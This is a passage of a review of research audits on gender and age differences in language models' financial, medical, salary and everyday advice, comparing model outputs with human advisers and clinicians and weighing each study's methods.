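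A keyword search can miss differences in what the model says about a topic. In one pair of answers, GPT-4o suggested that a man make small monthly payments into a mutual fund and that a woman use a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. In another, it suggested that a man look for work in retail or hospitality and that a woman train in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts. Some examples are harder to explain as more cautious advice for women. GPT-4o told one man to build an emergency fund of six months' expenses and the matching woman to save at least three.

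To assess such differences, Mahajan had a language model compare the answers to matched women and men. It rated over 96% of the pairs in the set without districts or castes as biased, and a human review of 200 cases agreed with 97% of its ratings. But each pair seems to contain only one answer for the woman and one for the man. Without knowing how often the model would rate two answers to the same person as biased, readers can't tell how much of the 96% is due to gender. The human review doesn't solve this, because a person can't tell from a single pair either.

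The keyword counts are more convincing because they compare hundreds or thousands of answers. But they cover only GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### An early test using occupations

The researchers behind *Implicit bias in LLMs* ran one of the earliest tests of investment advice, in which GPT-4 gave less risky and more patronising suggestions to people in typically female jobs. Every request came from a 30-year-old with $150,000 to invest. The researchers used three pairs of occupations and gave both people in each pair the same income:

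| Income | Typically female job | Typically male job |
|---|---|---|
| $41,000 | Pre-school teacher | Construction worker |
| $76,000 | Registered nurse | Web developer |
| $110,000 | Nurse practitioner | Engineering manager |

The researchers sent each of the six requests 400 times and sorted the recommendations into 12 types, such as retirement accounts, property and starting a business. The advice for typically female jobs was less risky and focused more on avoiding losses than on making gains.

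Matching the incomes was a good idea because otherwise the model could have been responding to pay. But a nurse and a web developer may still have different pensions, job security and knowledge of technology companies, and an adviser could reasonably take these into account. Three pairs of jobs were too few to average out such differences. Sending each request 400 times made the results for those six jobs more precise but did not separate gender from occupation. Adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the nurse's request would have tested the effect of gender more directly.

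The study is therefore better evidence that a job title changes the advice than that gender does. This still matters to users, who often mention their job when they ask about money and may not expect it to affect how simply the chatbot explains things.

### How human advisers compare

Human advisers, who are often the alternative to a chatbot, don't always treat women and men alike either. In *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025) analysed 27,000 real meetings between advisers and clients at a large German bank. The advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's own expensive funds to women, and more likely to give men a rebate on sales fees. An earlier version of the paper also reports that the funds recommended to women charged more even after accounting for risk.

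This may be statistical discrimination. In surveys, the bank's female clients had less financial knowledge and confidence on average and paid less attention to prices, so advisers may have used gender to guess who would accept a costly product. Women with more financial aptitude turned down recommendations more often.

The German study and the audits of chatbots measure different harms. A woman with fewer shares gives up some expected return but takes less risk, while a woman who pays a higher fee for the same risk gets no benefit from the extra cost. Foltyn and Olsson, and Choukhmane and colleagues, measured how much the models recommended holding in shares, not what the funds charged, so their results don't show whether chatbots also recommend more expensive products to women.

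In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) asked advisers linked to four pension funds in Italy to recommend an investment plan for a 25-year-old client. The client descriptions differed only in gender, much as in a counterfactual audit of a chatbot. The advisers were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a plan made up mainly of shares to women than to men, but they recommended about the same contributions for both.

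These advisers had no obvious reason to treat women differently. They earned fixed fees instead of commissions, and they did not think their female clients knew much less about finance or disliked risk much more. The gap remained when Curi and colleagues accounted for the advisers' beliefs about each client, so advisers' responses to average preferences don't explain it well.

Curi and colleagues think the advisers were unaware of their bias, and the advisers' later behavior supports this. The researchers told half of the advisers that a pilot study had found a gender gap in recommendations, then asked everyone to advise a second client. The gap disappeared among the advisers who had heard about it and stayed the same among the others. At the end of the survey, the researchers told all the advisers about the gap. Over the next five months, the gender gap in the plans that real clients chose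 was about 60% smaller than in the five months before.

The 22-point gap can't be compared directly with Foltyn and Olsson's 1.8 points, because the first is a difference in how often advisers recommended a type of plan and the second is a share of a portfolio. The estimated costs are easier to compare. Curi and colleagues calculate that women who followed the advisers' recommendations would retire with 13.4% less than identical men, while Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation gave a gap of 4.1%, part of which came from what women wrote. The two teams made different assumptions about returns and careers, but the difference between their estimates is large enough to suggest that GPT-5.2's advice was more even-handed than these advisers'.

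Some human advisers may treat women and men alike. Curi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by d'Astous and colleagues that found no economically meaningful difference between recommendations to women and men. One reason advisers sometimes go wrong, according to *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice* by Eyting, Hett and colleagues, is that they rely too much on group stereotypes and too little on the client's own attitude to risk. Choukhmane and colleagues mention research suggesting that models respond more strongly than human advisers to a stated attitude to risk. If so, a woman who says how much risk she wants to take may be more likely to get advice that reflects it from a chatbot than from a human adviser.

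Models may also be more cautious than human advisers with everyone. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, had 190 private bankers choose one of seven portfolios, from safest to riskiest, for each of ten fictional clients, then gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same task. When the models had no information about the bankers, ChatGPT's choices averaged 0.19 steps safer than the bankers', and Gemini's averaged 1.15 steps safer.

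Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that each step toward safety lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year. A client who switched from a banker to ChatGPT would therefore give up about 0.2 points a year, and one who switched to Gemini would give up more than one point. Both figures are larger than the 0.07 points in the worked example above. The bankers mostly served very wealthy people and made their choices in 2019 and 2020, so they may not represent the advisers available to most savers. But a woman's choice of adviser could easily matter more than the difference between what the same chatbot tells her and what it tells a man.

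## Medical and care recommendations by sex and age

Doctors often need to know a patient's sex and age, because both affect which diseases are likely, what symptoms they cause and which tests make sense. Researchers therefore have to find cases in which sex or age should not matter before they can treat a difference in a model's advice as a flaw.

Studies have found that some models change their medical advice when only the patient's sex changes, but changing the tone of a message often affects the advice more. The studies disagree on whether models recommend less care for women or for men. In some of the largest studies, the biggest gaps concern transgender and homeless patients.

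### Finding cases where sex should not matter

The easiest method is to filter out cases that involve sex-specific conditions. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, started with 100 questions attached to invented cancer patients and 175 health questions from Reddit. After they removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, 61 of the cancer questions and 147 of the Reddit questions remained.

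In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the list of words they used to filter cases. The list includes "pregnant", "prostate", "thyroid" and "ultrasound", so it excludes some cases in which sex hardly matters, such as an ultrasound of the liver. It also lets through illnesses that affect men and women differently. In one of the Reddit questions, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. Nothing in her question is specific to women, but a widely used score for stroke risk has traditionally added a point for being female.

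The follow-up used a better method and asked ten physicians to judge a large sample of the cases, with three judging each version. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could notice that only the sex had changed. If most doctors recommend the same thing for the woman and the man, there is little reason for a model to recommend something different.

The doctors' answers don't prove that sex is irrelevant, because the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the patient needed to be seen in person. A doctor might answer yes for both patients but want to see one of them sooner. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) makes a related distinction by asking models separately whether a patient's gender is relevant to a diagnosis and whether it is necessary for one. Sex can make a disease more likely even when a doctor could diagnose it without knowing the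 patient's sex.

### Whether to stay at home or see a doctor

Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) tested the advice models give to patients, which a doctor would not normally check before the patient acted on it. They gave patients' questions to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Each question had an original version and nine altered ones. One alteration swapped the patient's sex, one removed it, two changed the tone, and five made superficial changes such as typos or stray spaces. The researchers then used the smaller Llama model, which was also one of the four being tested, to record whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

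To allow for random variation, the researchers also sent the original questions again and subtracted the resulting changes. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice changed after some of the alterations.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home | Advice on seeing a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Sex removed | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| More hesitant wording | 9.8 | 1.8 |
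| More colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 |

The figures for managing at home have margins of error of about two to five points, so the patient's sex may not have affected the models' advice any more than typos did. Colourful wording had the largest effect. Earlier research associates both colourful and hesitant wording with female writers, so a woman who writes that way might get different advice without mentioning her sex.

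Across most of the alterations, the models changed their advice about whether to see a clinician more often for female patients than for male ones. They also wrongly told women not to see a clinician more often than men. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models were more likely to wrongly give that advice to women. Adding stray spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. The gaps were similar when the researchers removed all signs of sex and grouped patients by the sex the model guessed.

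These gaps are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than they appear, because the female and male patients were different people with different complaints. If more of the women's cases were borderline, any change to the text would alter the advice for more of them. The researchers also used the smaller Llama model to swap the patients' sex, which may have introduced other differences. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that the answers change, and that they don't claim any particular change will happen reliably.

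The study also tested diagnosis in simulated conversations, using 1,333 cases written by clinicians. Swapping the patient's sex lowered accuracy by 7.4% in conversations with several turns. Typos lowered it by 6.5% and stray spaces by 9.1%, which again suggests that the models are sensitive to almost any change.

#### Comparing models with doctors

The 2026 follow-up is larger and has better evidence of what the right advice was. It covers 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, with 7,356 judgements from doctors and 226,191 answers from five models. All five are well behind today's leading chatbots. Nearly three-quarters of the versions come from medical exam questions and dermatology cases, so they read more like a doctor's notes than a patient's message.

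With the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors themselves (90.5%). Its agreement fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers made the wording more colourful. The changes could be as small as adding "really" to a complaint about arms that sometimes hurt after a sneeze. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, changing or removing the patient's sex had less effect than changing the tone.

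Some models were much more stable than others. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points of accuracy after every kind of change, including both changes to the patient's sex. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, never lost more than 3.6 points, although it was the least accurate before the changes.

Gourabathina and colleagues then kept only the cases in which most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the change. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the two changes to sex and the two changes to tone.

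| Who advised | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The doctors' stability partly results from how the researchers chose these cases. They did not select cases by how the models behaved, so the models' losses are more informative. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier comparison, also found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the writing style changed.

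The two studies by Gourabathina and colleagues seem to disagree about whether models err toward too little care or too much. The first mainly reports that the changes led models to recommend less care, while the second found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and often did so even more after the changes. The studies used different models and cases, and the first study's main measures of harm counted only reductions in care. The second study's main results show how often a change of sex moved a model away from the doctors' advice, but not whether models recommended more care for women or for men.

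### The same headache at 25, 38 and 65

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested more recent models and found much larger gaps, but for only one set of symptoms: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. The patient was a man or a woman aged 25, 38 or 65, or a 38-year-old who did not state a gender. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to an emergency room.

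| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At 25, all three models sent men to the emergency room far more often than women. At 38, Claude treated both alike, and GPT's 20-point gap could be due to chance. At 65, no model showed a gap. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the patient's gender. Claude sent every 38-year-old woman to the emergency room, while Gemini sent none.

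Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain without a tumour or other known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and mainly affects women of childbearing age. According to Wong, the models diagnose young women with this condition and then recommend a doctor's appointment, because doctors usually treat it outside hospital. For men, the models give more weight to a possible tumour, which they treat as an emergency.

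This explanation fits Claude's answers about 25-year-olds well. Claude mentioned the condition for every man and every woman, but it also listed a possible mass in the brain for 97% of the men and sent the same share to the emergency room. The explanation fits Gemini less well. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers to women aged 25 and 38, yet sent none of them to the emergency room. Claude also diagnosed the condition in 87% of 38-year-old women and still sent them all there.

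If Wong is right about the mechanism, the models' advice rests on a wrong inference from a true fact about sex. The condition is more common in young women, so it should rank high among their possible diagnoses. But it can cause permanent loss of sight, and Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. An audit that checked only whether the diagnosis was plausible would miss this error.

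No doctors reviewed the case, so the study can't show whether the models sent too few women to the emergency room or too many men. The gap may also be smaller in practice than in the table, because the models had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and many of the answers that sent women to a doctor's appointment also called for "urgent evaluation". A chatbot that could ask follow-up questions might rely less on the patient's gender. The result is a good reason to test these models on many more symptoms, but it doesn't establish how they treat women in general.

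### Recommendations to doctors and nurses

Other studies test models as assistants to clinicians. A doctor or nurse can overrule a bad recommendation, which gives the patient some protection. But clinicians, like patients, usually see only one answer, so they have nothing to compare it with.

#### Emergency and stomach cases

The best-known of these studies found its largest effects for characteristics other than sex and age. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered nine models, 1,000 emergency cases and 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* in Becker's Hospital Review. An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), reports 432,000 answers about 500 cases. Each case had one version with no personal details and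 23 that added a label, such as the patient's ethnicity, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. The models decided how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

The mental health question produced by far the largest differences. Models recommended an assessment about 41% more often for homeless patients and 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label raised the mental health score by up to 0.32, while the significant increases in urgency were all below 0.02. The main results do not report a general gap between women and men, and they cannot show differences by age because every version of a case gave the same age.

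In one case, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as bisexual, gay, transgender or heterosexual, but not when it gave no such details. The models may therefore have treated any mention of sexual orientation as relevant to the complaint. Two doctors who reviewed cases like this found no clinical reason for an assessment.

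The researchers then questioned GPT-4o about 40 such recommendations. It justified 30 of them by citing the patient's group, for example because the group is more vulnerable to mental illness. When challenged, it withdrew 20 of those 30, but only four of the ten for which it had not mentioned the group. A doctor who asks the model for its reasons may catch errors more easily when it cites the patient's group than when it doesn't.

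*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 136,000 answers from ten models about 100 patients with stomach and bowel complaints. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. The odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman as for a patient without a label, 1.63 times as high for a homeless Black patient and 1.49 times as high for a patient with a low income. The researchers do not report a separate gap between women and men or between age groups.

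#### Diagnosis and pain treatment in Chinese models

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared women with men directly. The study tested three Chinese models, versions of Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases whose diagnosis should depend little, if at all, on who the patient was. It varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance in every combination and collected 45,600 answers.

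Changing the patient's sex changed how high the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in eight of the 19 cases, but the changes did not consistently favour women or men. In one emergency case, the models ranked acid reflux, the correct diagnosis, higher for women and a blood clot in the lung, which was less likely but more dangerous, higher for men. Recommendations for scans such as CT and MRI did not differ significantly by sex or any other characteristic.

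In a separate test, the models rated their agreement with statements about what patients needed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed more strongly with treating pain when the patient was a man, with ratings of 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women in one case, and 3.24 and 3.07 in another. These gaps are about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. They match the well-known complaint that doctors undertreat women's pain, but a difference of 0.13 on a rating scale doesn't show that a woman would go without a painkiller.

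Changing the patient's sex affected Ernie's ranking of the preferred diagnosis in only three cases, compared with eight for Baichuan and nine for Qwen. But when the researchers asked the models to invent patients for teaching, 79% of Ernie's patients with high blood pressure were male, while men make up about 42% of people with the condition in China. A model can therefore give fairly equal recommendations and still misrepresent who gets ill.

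#### Nursing plans for an angry patient

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of ... Nursing Care*, asked GPT-4 for nursing plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse who has failed to find a vein for a drip. They created 96 versions of the patient by varying sex, age, income, education and residence, and requested 100 plans for each, or 9,600 in total. Two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan covered.

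Almost every plan included communication and emotional support, whoever the patient was. Plans for women were 14% more likely than plans for men to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, 10% less likely to cover safety and risk, and 14% less likely to suggest training for the nurse.

Experienced cardiac nurses then rated 500 of the plans. They scored the plans for men 0.34 points higher for safety on a five-point scale, but found no clear difference in how complete or practical the plans were. The safety gap is one of the more worrying results in this group of studies because experts judged the quality of the plans. It may be specific to the scenario, though. GPT-4 may have emphasized safety more for men because it treats an angry man as more dangerous than an angry woman, in which case the gap could disappear for a calm patient. The study can't test this because all 9,600 runs used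 the same scenario.

### How often studies find bias

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review by a partly different team, found 24 studies published by July 2024. Of the 16 that examined gender, 15 reported bias, which gives the impression that gender bias is nearly universal.

That figure is weak evidence about medical advice, because many of the studies tested something else. One compared letters of recommendation for women and men, and another looked at the adjectives that Spanish models associate with each sex. The reviewers also warn that researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no bias. Wong cites the review as showing gender bias in over 90% of the models evaluated, but the figure is a share of studies.

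The one study of gender that found no bias tested how well GPT-4 recognised emotions. Andreadis and colleagues found no significant bias by race, age or sex in GPT-4's diagnoses, but GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often to older people. A model can therefore give two patients the same diagnosis and still advise them differently about what to do next.

### When age changes the recommendation

Researchers find it harder to show that age is medically irrelevant than that sex is, because age affects the risk of so many diseases. For all three models in Wong's test, the largest gap between age groups was wider than the largest gap between women and men, though only slightly for Claude. Gemini recommended the emergency room to none of the women aged 25 or 38 but to 90% of those aged 65. Claude recommended it to 7% of women aged 25 and to all of those aged 38. Some of this caution may be justified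 because, for example, the same symptoms at 65 could point to temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries in the head. It is less clear why a 25-year-old woman with failing vision should wait for an appointment.

The nursing plans raise the same difficulty. GPT-4's plans for patients aged 65 and over were 62% more likely than plans for younger patients to involve the family, 33% more likely to cover pain and medication, and 22% less likely to suggest training for the nurse. An older heart patient may well need more help from relatives, but the scenario did not include such a need, and a failed needle insertion hurts younger patients too. The expert nurses found no clear difference in quality between plans for the oldest and middle-aged patients. Bai and colleagues treat the differences in content as bias, although they did not ask the nurses whether a patient's age should have changed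 the plan.

Weeber and colleagues found that models told older people to seek medical help more often. This is firmer evidence that models treat people differently by age without justification, because doctors had confirmed that the right answers were the same for everyone. The direction of the difference is not settled, since an Oxford study found that models told older users to see a doctor less often.

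## Advice to older people and to teenagers

Researchers have studied age far less than gender. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published in four leading venues over ten years, and found that 151 examined gender and 39 examined age. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) still describes age as far less studied than gender or race. Several audits from 2026 varied age, but most treated it as one attribute among several. Much of the research specifically about age examines how models describe older people rather than the advice models give them.

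Audits disagree about whether models suggest higher or lower salaries to older users. In one study, models suggested lower salaries to older users when their age appeared only in past conversations, but another study that reused the same questions found that models suggested higher salaries when older users stated their age. Teenagers also get different advice, partly for medical reasons and partly because companies deliberately apply separate rules to them.

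### Age inferred from past conversations

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether models give different answers when the only sign of a user's identity is an earlier chat. The study used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, from a dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. It placed each conversation before each of 534 fixed questions, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. This produced about 4.3 million prompts for each of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (32 billion).

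| Topic | Questions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 102 | Whether the model recommended seeking medical help |
| Legal information | 100 | Whether the answer favoured the user in a dispute |
| US government benefits | 100 | Whether the model said the user was eligible |
| Politically charged facts | 132 | Whether the answer fitted a liberal or a conservative outlook |
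| Salary | 100 | The starting salary to ask for |

The questions were meant to have the same right answer no matter who asked. A doctor checked the medical questions for this, and the salary questions specified the job, type of company, location, education and work experience. Most questions required a yes or no. For these, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" rather than finished answers, so they could detect shifts too small for a user to notice.

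The sensitivity score is the percentage of questions on which a model's answers to one group differed significantly from its answers to a reference group, such as users aged 18 to 24. The bias score shows whether the differences ran in the same direction across a whole topic. Suppose a model recommends a doctor significantly more often to older users on 30 questions out of 100 and significantly less often on another 30. Its sensitivity is 60%, but its bias is close to zero because the differences cancel out.

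Both models were particularly sensitive to the user's age, religion and region. For these characteristics, the models changed their answers to at least half of the questions in some topics, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some of the changes were consistently in one direction. The models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, suggested lower starting salaries to them for the same job and qualifications, and gave them more conservative answers to factual questions.

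The medical result is the most worrying of these, because if age did matter for some of the symptoms, it would usually be a reason for more caution with an older person.

The results for gender don't fit the usual picture of models undervaluing women:

- Llama suggested higher starting salaries to women than to men, and Qwen suggested higher ones to non-binary users. The paper's abstract mentions higher salaries for women without adding that only one of the two models showed this.
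- Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified for government benefits, although the eligibility rules did not depend on gender.
- Llama gave women and non-binary users more legally favourable answers.
- Both models gave women and non-binary users more liberal answers to factual questions.
- Qwen was less likely to tell non-binary users than men to seek medical help.

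The differences were small. The largest salary gap by gender or ethnicity was just over $400, about a quarter of the smallest gap Born and colleagues found between women and men. The charts for gender and ethnicity also imply an average shift of at most about three percentage points on a yes-or-no question where the model was evenly split.

For each medical symptom, Kearney and colleagues also picked the duration and wording about which the model was least certain, which would make differences easier to find. A model is easier to sway on whether a two-day headache needs a doctor than on whether a broken leg does. This selection probably makes the sensitivity scores higher than for a random set of health questions, but borderline symptoms are also the ones people are most likely to ask about.

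It is harder to tell what the models were responding to than in a counterfactual audit, because the older and younger users were different people who had talked about different things. Some may also have stated their age outright. The researchers adjusted for gender, ethnicity and conversation type when estimating the effect of age, but not for what each person had said. This matters most for the political questions, because many of the conversations were about the user's values or a controversial subject. If older users had expressed more conservative opinions, the models may have been adapting their answers to those opinions rather than to age.

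The switch from a topic such as religion to a question about a sore throat was also more abrupt than in most real chats. Kearney and colleagues tested only two models, both well behind the current leading ones, and limited their answers to a single word or number. Even so, prompts that include real conversations are closer to ordinary use than prompts that state the user's age.

### When users state their age

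To compare identity cues, Weeber and colleagues reused 100 questions from each of the five topics. When users stated their age, the results for older people were the opposite of the Oxford ones. The models more often told them to see a doctor, suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher, and more often said they were eligible for benefits. None of this happened when the models had to work out a user's age from a name or a past conversation.

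Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models may assume older people have more work experience or more health problems. Either assumption could be true on average, but the models had little reason to rely on either, because the salary questions already stated the applicant's experience and the benefit questions gave the facts that decided eligibility.

The two studies can both be right. Stating an age seems to raise the salary that models suggest to older people, while traces of age in a conversation may lower it slightly. Weeber and colleagues took their human conversations from the same dataset as Kearney and colleagues but selected only five for each kind of user, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The two studies also tested different models. If the pattern holds, a 60-year-old who writes "I am 60" could get a higher salary figure than a younger applicant, while one who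 doesn't mention their age but has a long chat history could get a lower figure.

### Money, work and places to go

Models may give too little weight to age in investment advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their portfolio recommendations mainly on a client's stated risk tolerance and failed to combine age, income, the time until the client needed the money, and how easily the client could access savings. Financial advisers have to judge both a client's willingness to take risks and capacity to absorb a loss. A 70-year-old who enjoys risk but will soon need the money has little capacity to absorb a loss. Web search helped somewhat, because the models then took more of the client's circumstances into account.

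The study by Choukhmane and colleagues is more reassuring, because GPT-5.2 recommended holding less in shares from about age 45. But the decline was gentler than in a typical target-date fund, a retirement fund that automatically moves out of shares as its owner ages. The older people in the simulation also differed from the younger ones in wealth, employment and the messages they sent, so the decline doesn't show how much age alone affected the advice. GPT-5.2 was also more likely to recommend individual company shares to older people, with about 35% getting this advice by retirement, though the recommended amounts averaged only 2–3% of their savings.

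The best evidence on age and work concerns models' attitudes. *BiasLab* (2026) had ten models respond to the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and to the same claim about older workers. All ten firmly rejected the first claim, but they agreed with the second much less strongly, and some were nearly neutral. When the two responses were combined, nine models leaned toward older workers, though one of the ten results could be due to chance. Testing only the first claim would have made the models look much more favourable to older workers than they were. Even a model that rejects a blunt claim about younger workers might still steer a 60-year-old away from a demanding job, which this test would not detect.

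Recommendations of places to visit vary more clearly with age. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that models recommended the most distant and least income-segregated venues to users aged 18 to 29. With each older group, the recommended venues were closer to home and more segregated. An older person with a bad hip may appreciate a shorter trip, but one who walks ten miles a day would not know about the more distant venues the model had left out.

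To check whether models were guessing what people could afford, the researchers compared requests with and without a stated budget. Without one, 13 comparisons across age, income, sex and whether the user lived in the city showed significant differences. Eight were still significant when the request included a budget. The remaining differences resemble real patterns in how people move around cities, so here again models are applying group averages to individuals.

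The wording of an age can change how much it affects a recommendation. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) measured how much a small Llama model's film recommendations changed between a younger and an older user. The score was 0.643 when the prompts contrasted someone "in their 30s" with someone "in their 60s", but 0.469 for a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old, although the age gap was 30 years in both cases. Different suggestions aren't necessarily a fault, since people born 30 years apart grew up with different films.

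### How models describe older people

Many of the most quoted findings about age come from tests in which nobody asked the model for advice. In *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, Hong and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o describe the personality of a person aged 10, 20 and so on up to 90. They collected 100 descriptions for each age in February 2025 and scored every sentence for warmth and competence, the two dimensions psychologists commonly use to analyse stereotypes.

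Hong and Choi conclude that GPT-4o described people aged 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger people. However, the warmth it attributed to people peaked at age 40 and then fell slightly, with the lowest levels at 10 and 20. Competence peaked at 30 and declined steadily from 60.

Their word counts suggest that "less competent" is not quite accurate either. The table shows what share of the words in the descriptions were positive words for two parts of competence.

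| Age described | Ability, such as skill and knowledge | Assertiveness, such as confidence and drive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| 70 | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| 90 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

By this measure, GPT-4o described 90-year-olds as slightly more able than 30-year-olds but far less assertive. The stereotype is of a wise person who no longer wants much. GPT-4o also described people aged 70, 80 and 90 in very similar ways, while its descriptions of people aged 30, 40 and 50 varied more.

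The prompt gave the model only an age, so any answer had to be a generalisation. The results show which generalisations GPT-4o made, but not whether it would apply them to a 70-year-old who had described her plans.

In a 2026 follow-up by Hong and Choi, *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, GPT-4o and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both described people over 60 as warmer, less competent and less ambitious. DeepSeek's descriptions were less warm than GPT-4o's and used words such as "quiet". *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Ren and Song, 2024), which used a different method, found instead that six earlier models associated older people with high competence as well as high warmth. The models showed less hostility toward older people than human participants did, but about as much benevolent ageism, which means treating older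 people kindly while assuming they need help.

*Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (2025) found stereotypes about older people's skill with technology, their physical and mental decline, and the jobs they do. Some appeared even in responses that were not openly biased.

Stories show more clearly how such assumptions could affect advice, because characters have to make decisions. Sojib and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 write 594 short stories about everyday subjects such as online banking, making friends and career growth. Each prompt asked for a story for an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person.

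In about 55% of the stories about older adults, a younger character helped the main character. Sometimes the help became control, as when a daughter decided to renovate her father's home and told him, "It's for your safety, Dad". Technology mostly helped older characters cope and younger ones try something new. Praise was sometimes backhanded, as in the sentence about Margaret that gives the paper its title.

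However, older characters still solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger characters, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the repetition came from particular models rather than from a general view of old age. Gemini, for example, named 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur.

The stories about "a person" may matter more for advice. Their main characters had a median age of 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. If models also assume that a user is about 30 when they give advice, a 55-year-old who doesn't mention her age could get suggestions suited to a 30-year-old. We can't tell from the stories whether this happens, but an audit could check by comparing the advice models give when no age is stated with the advice they give to users who say they are 30 or 55.

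### Messages aimed at an age group

In persuasion, unlike advice, one person prompts the model and another reads the result. For *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote short messages for or against clean energy, aimed at women or men in four age groups. In the messages for people aged 65 and over, words such as "kind" and "caring" made up a much larger share of the words related to age stereotypes, with odds ratios above 6 for two models and 3.4 for the third.

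These ratios look dramatic, but they come from the smaller of two tests, in which each model wrote only four messages for each age group. The larger test used 1,320 messages and added a US region and a theme, such as the economy or patriotism. Islam scored how forceful each message was by adding up three features of its wording:

forcefulness = active verbs minus passive-sounding ones + certain words minus hedging ones + commands

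The score's first two parts run from −1 to 1, and commands get a lower weight. All three models used more certain language in messages to men than in messages to women, and for GPT-4o and Llama the whole score was clearly higher for men. Differences in forcefulness between age groups varied by model. So the audit supports the claim that models use warm words with older readers, but not that they generally write weaker arguments for them. It measured only wording, and a gentle message might persuade a retired reader better than a forceful one.

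### Quitting smoking at 16

One of the most detailed audits of advice to teenagers is about smoking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) wrote introductions for 12 smokers, three each aged 16, 21, 40 and 68, who claimed different levels of medical knowledge. They put four questions about quitting to six models in April and May 2026, repeating each question five times. The table shows how often the answers named prescription drugs that help people stop smoking.

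| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 | Age 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
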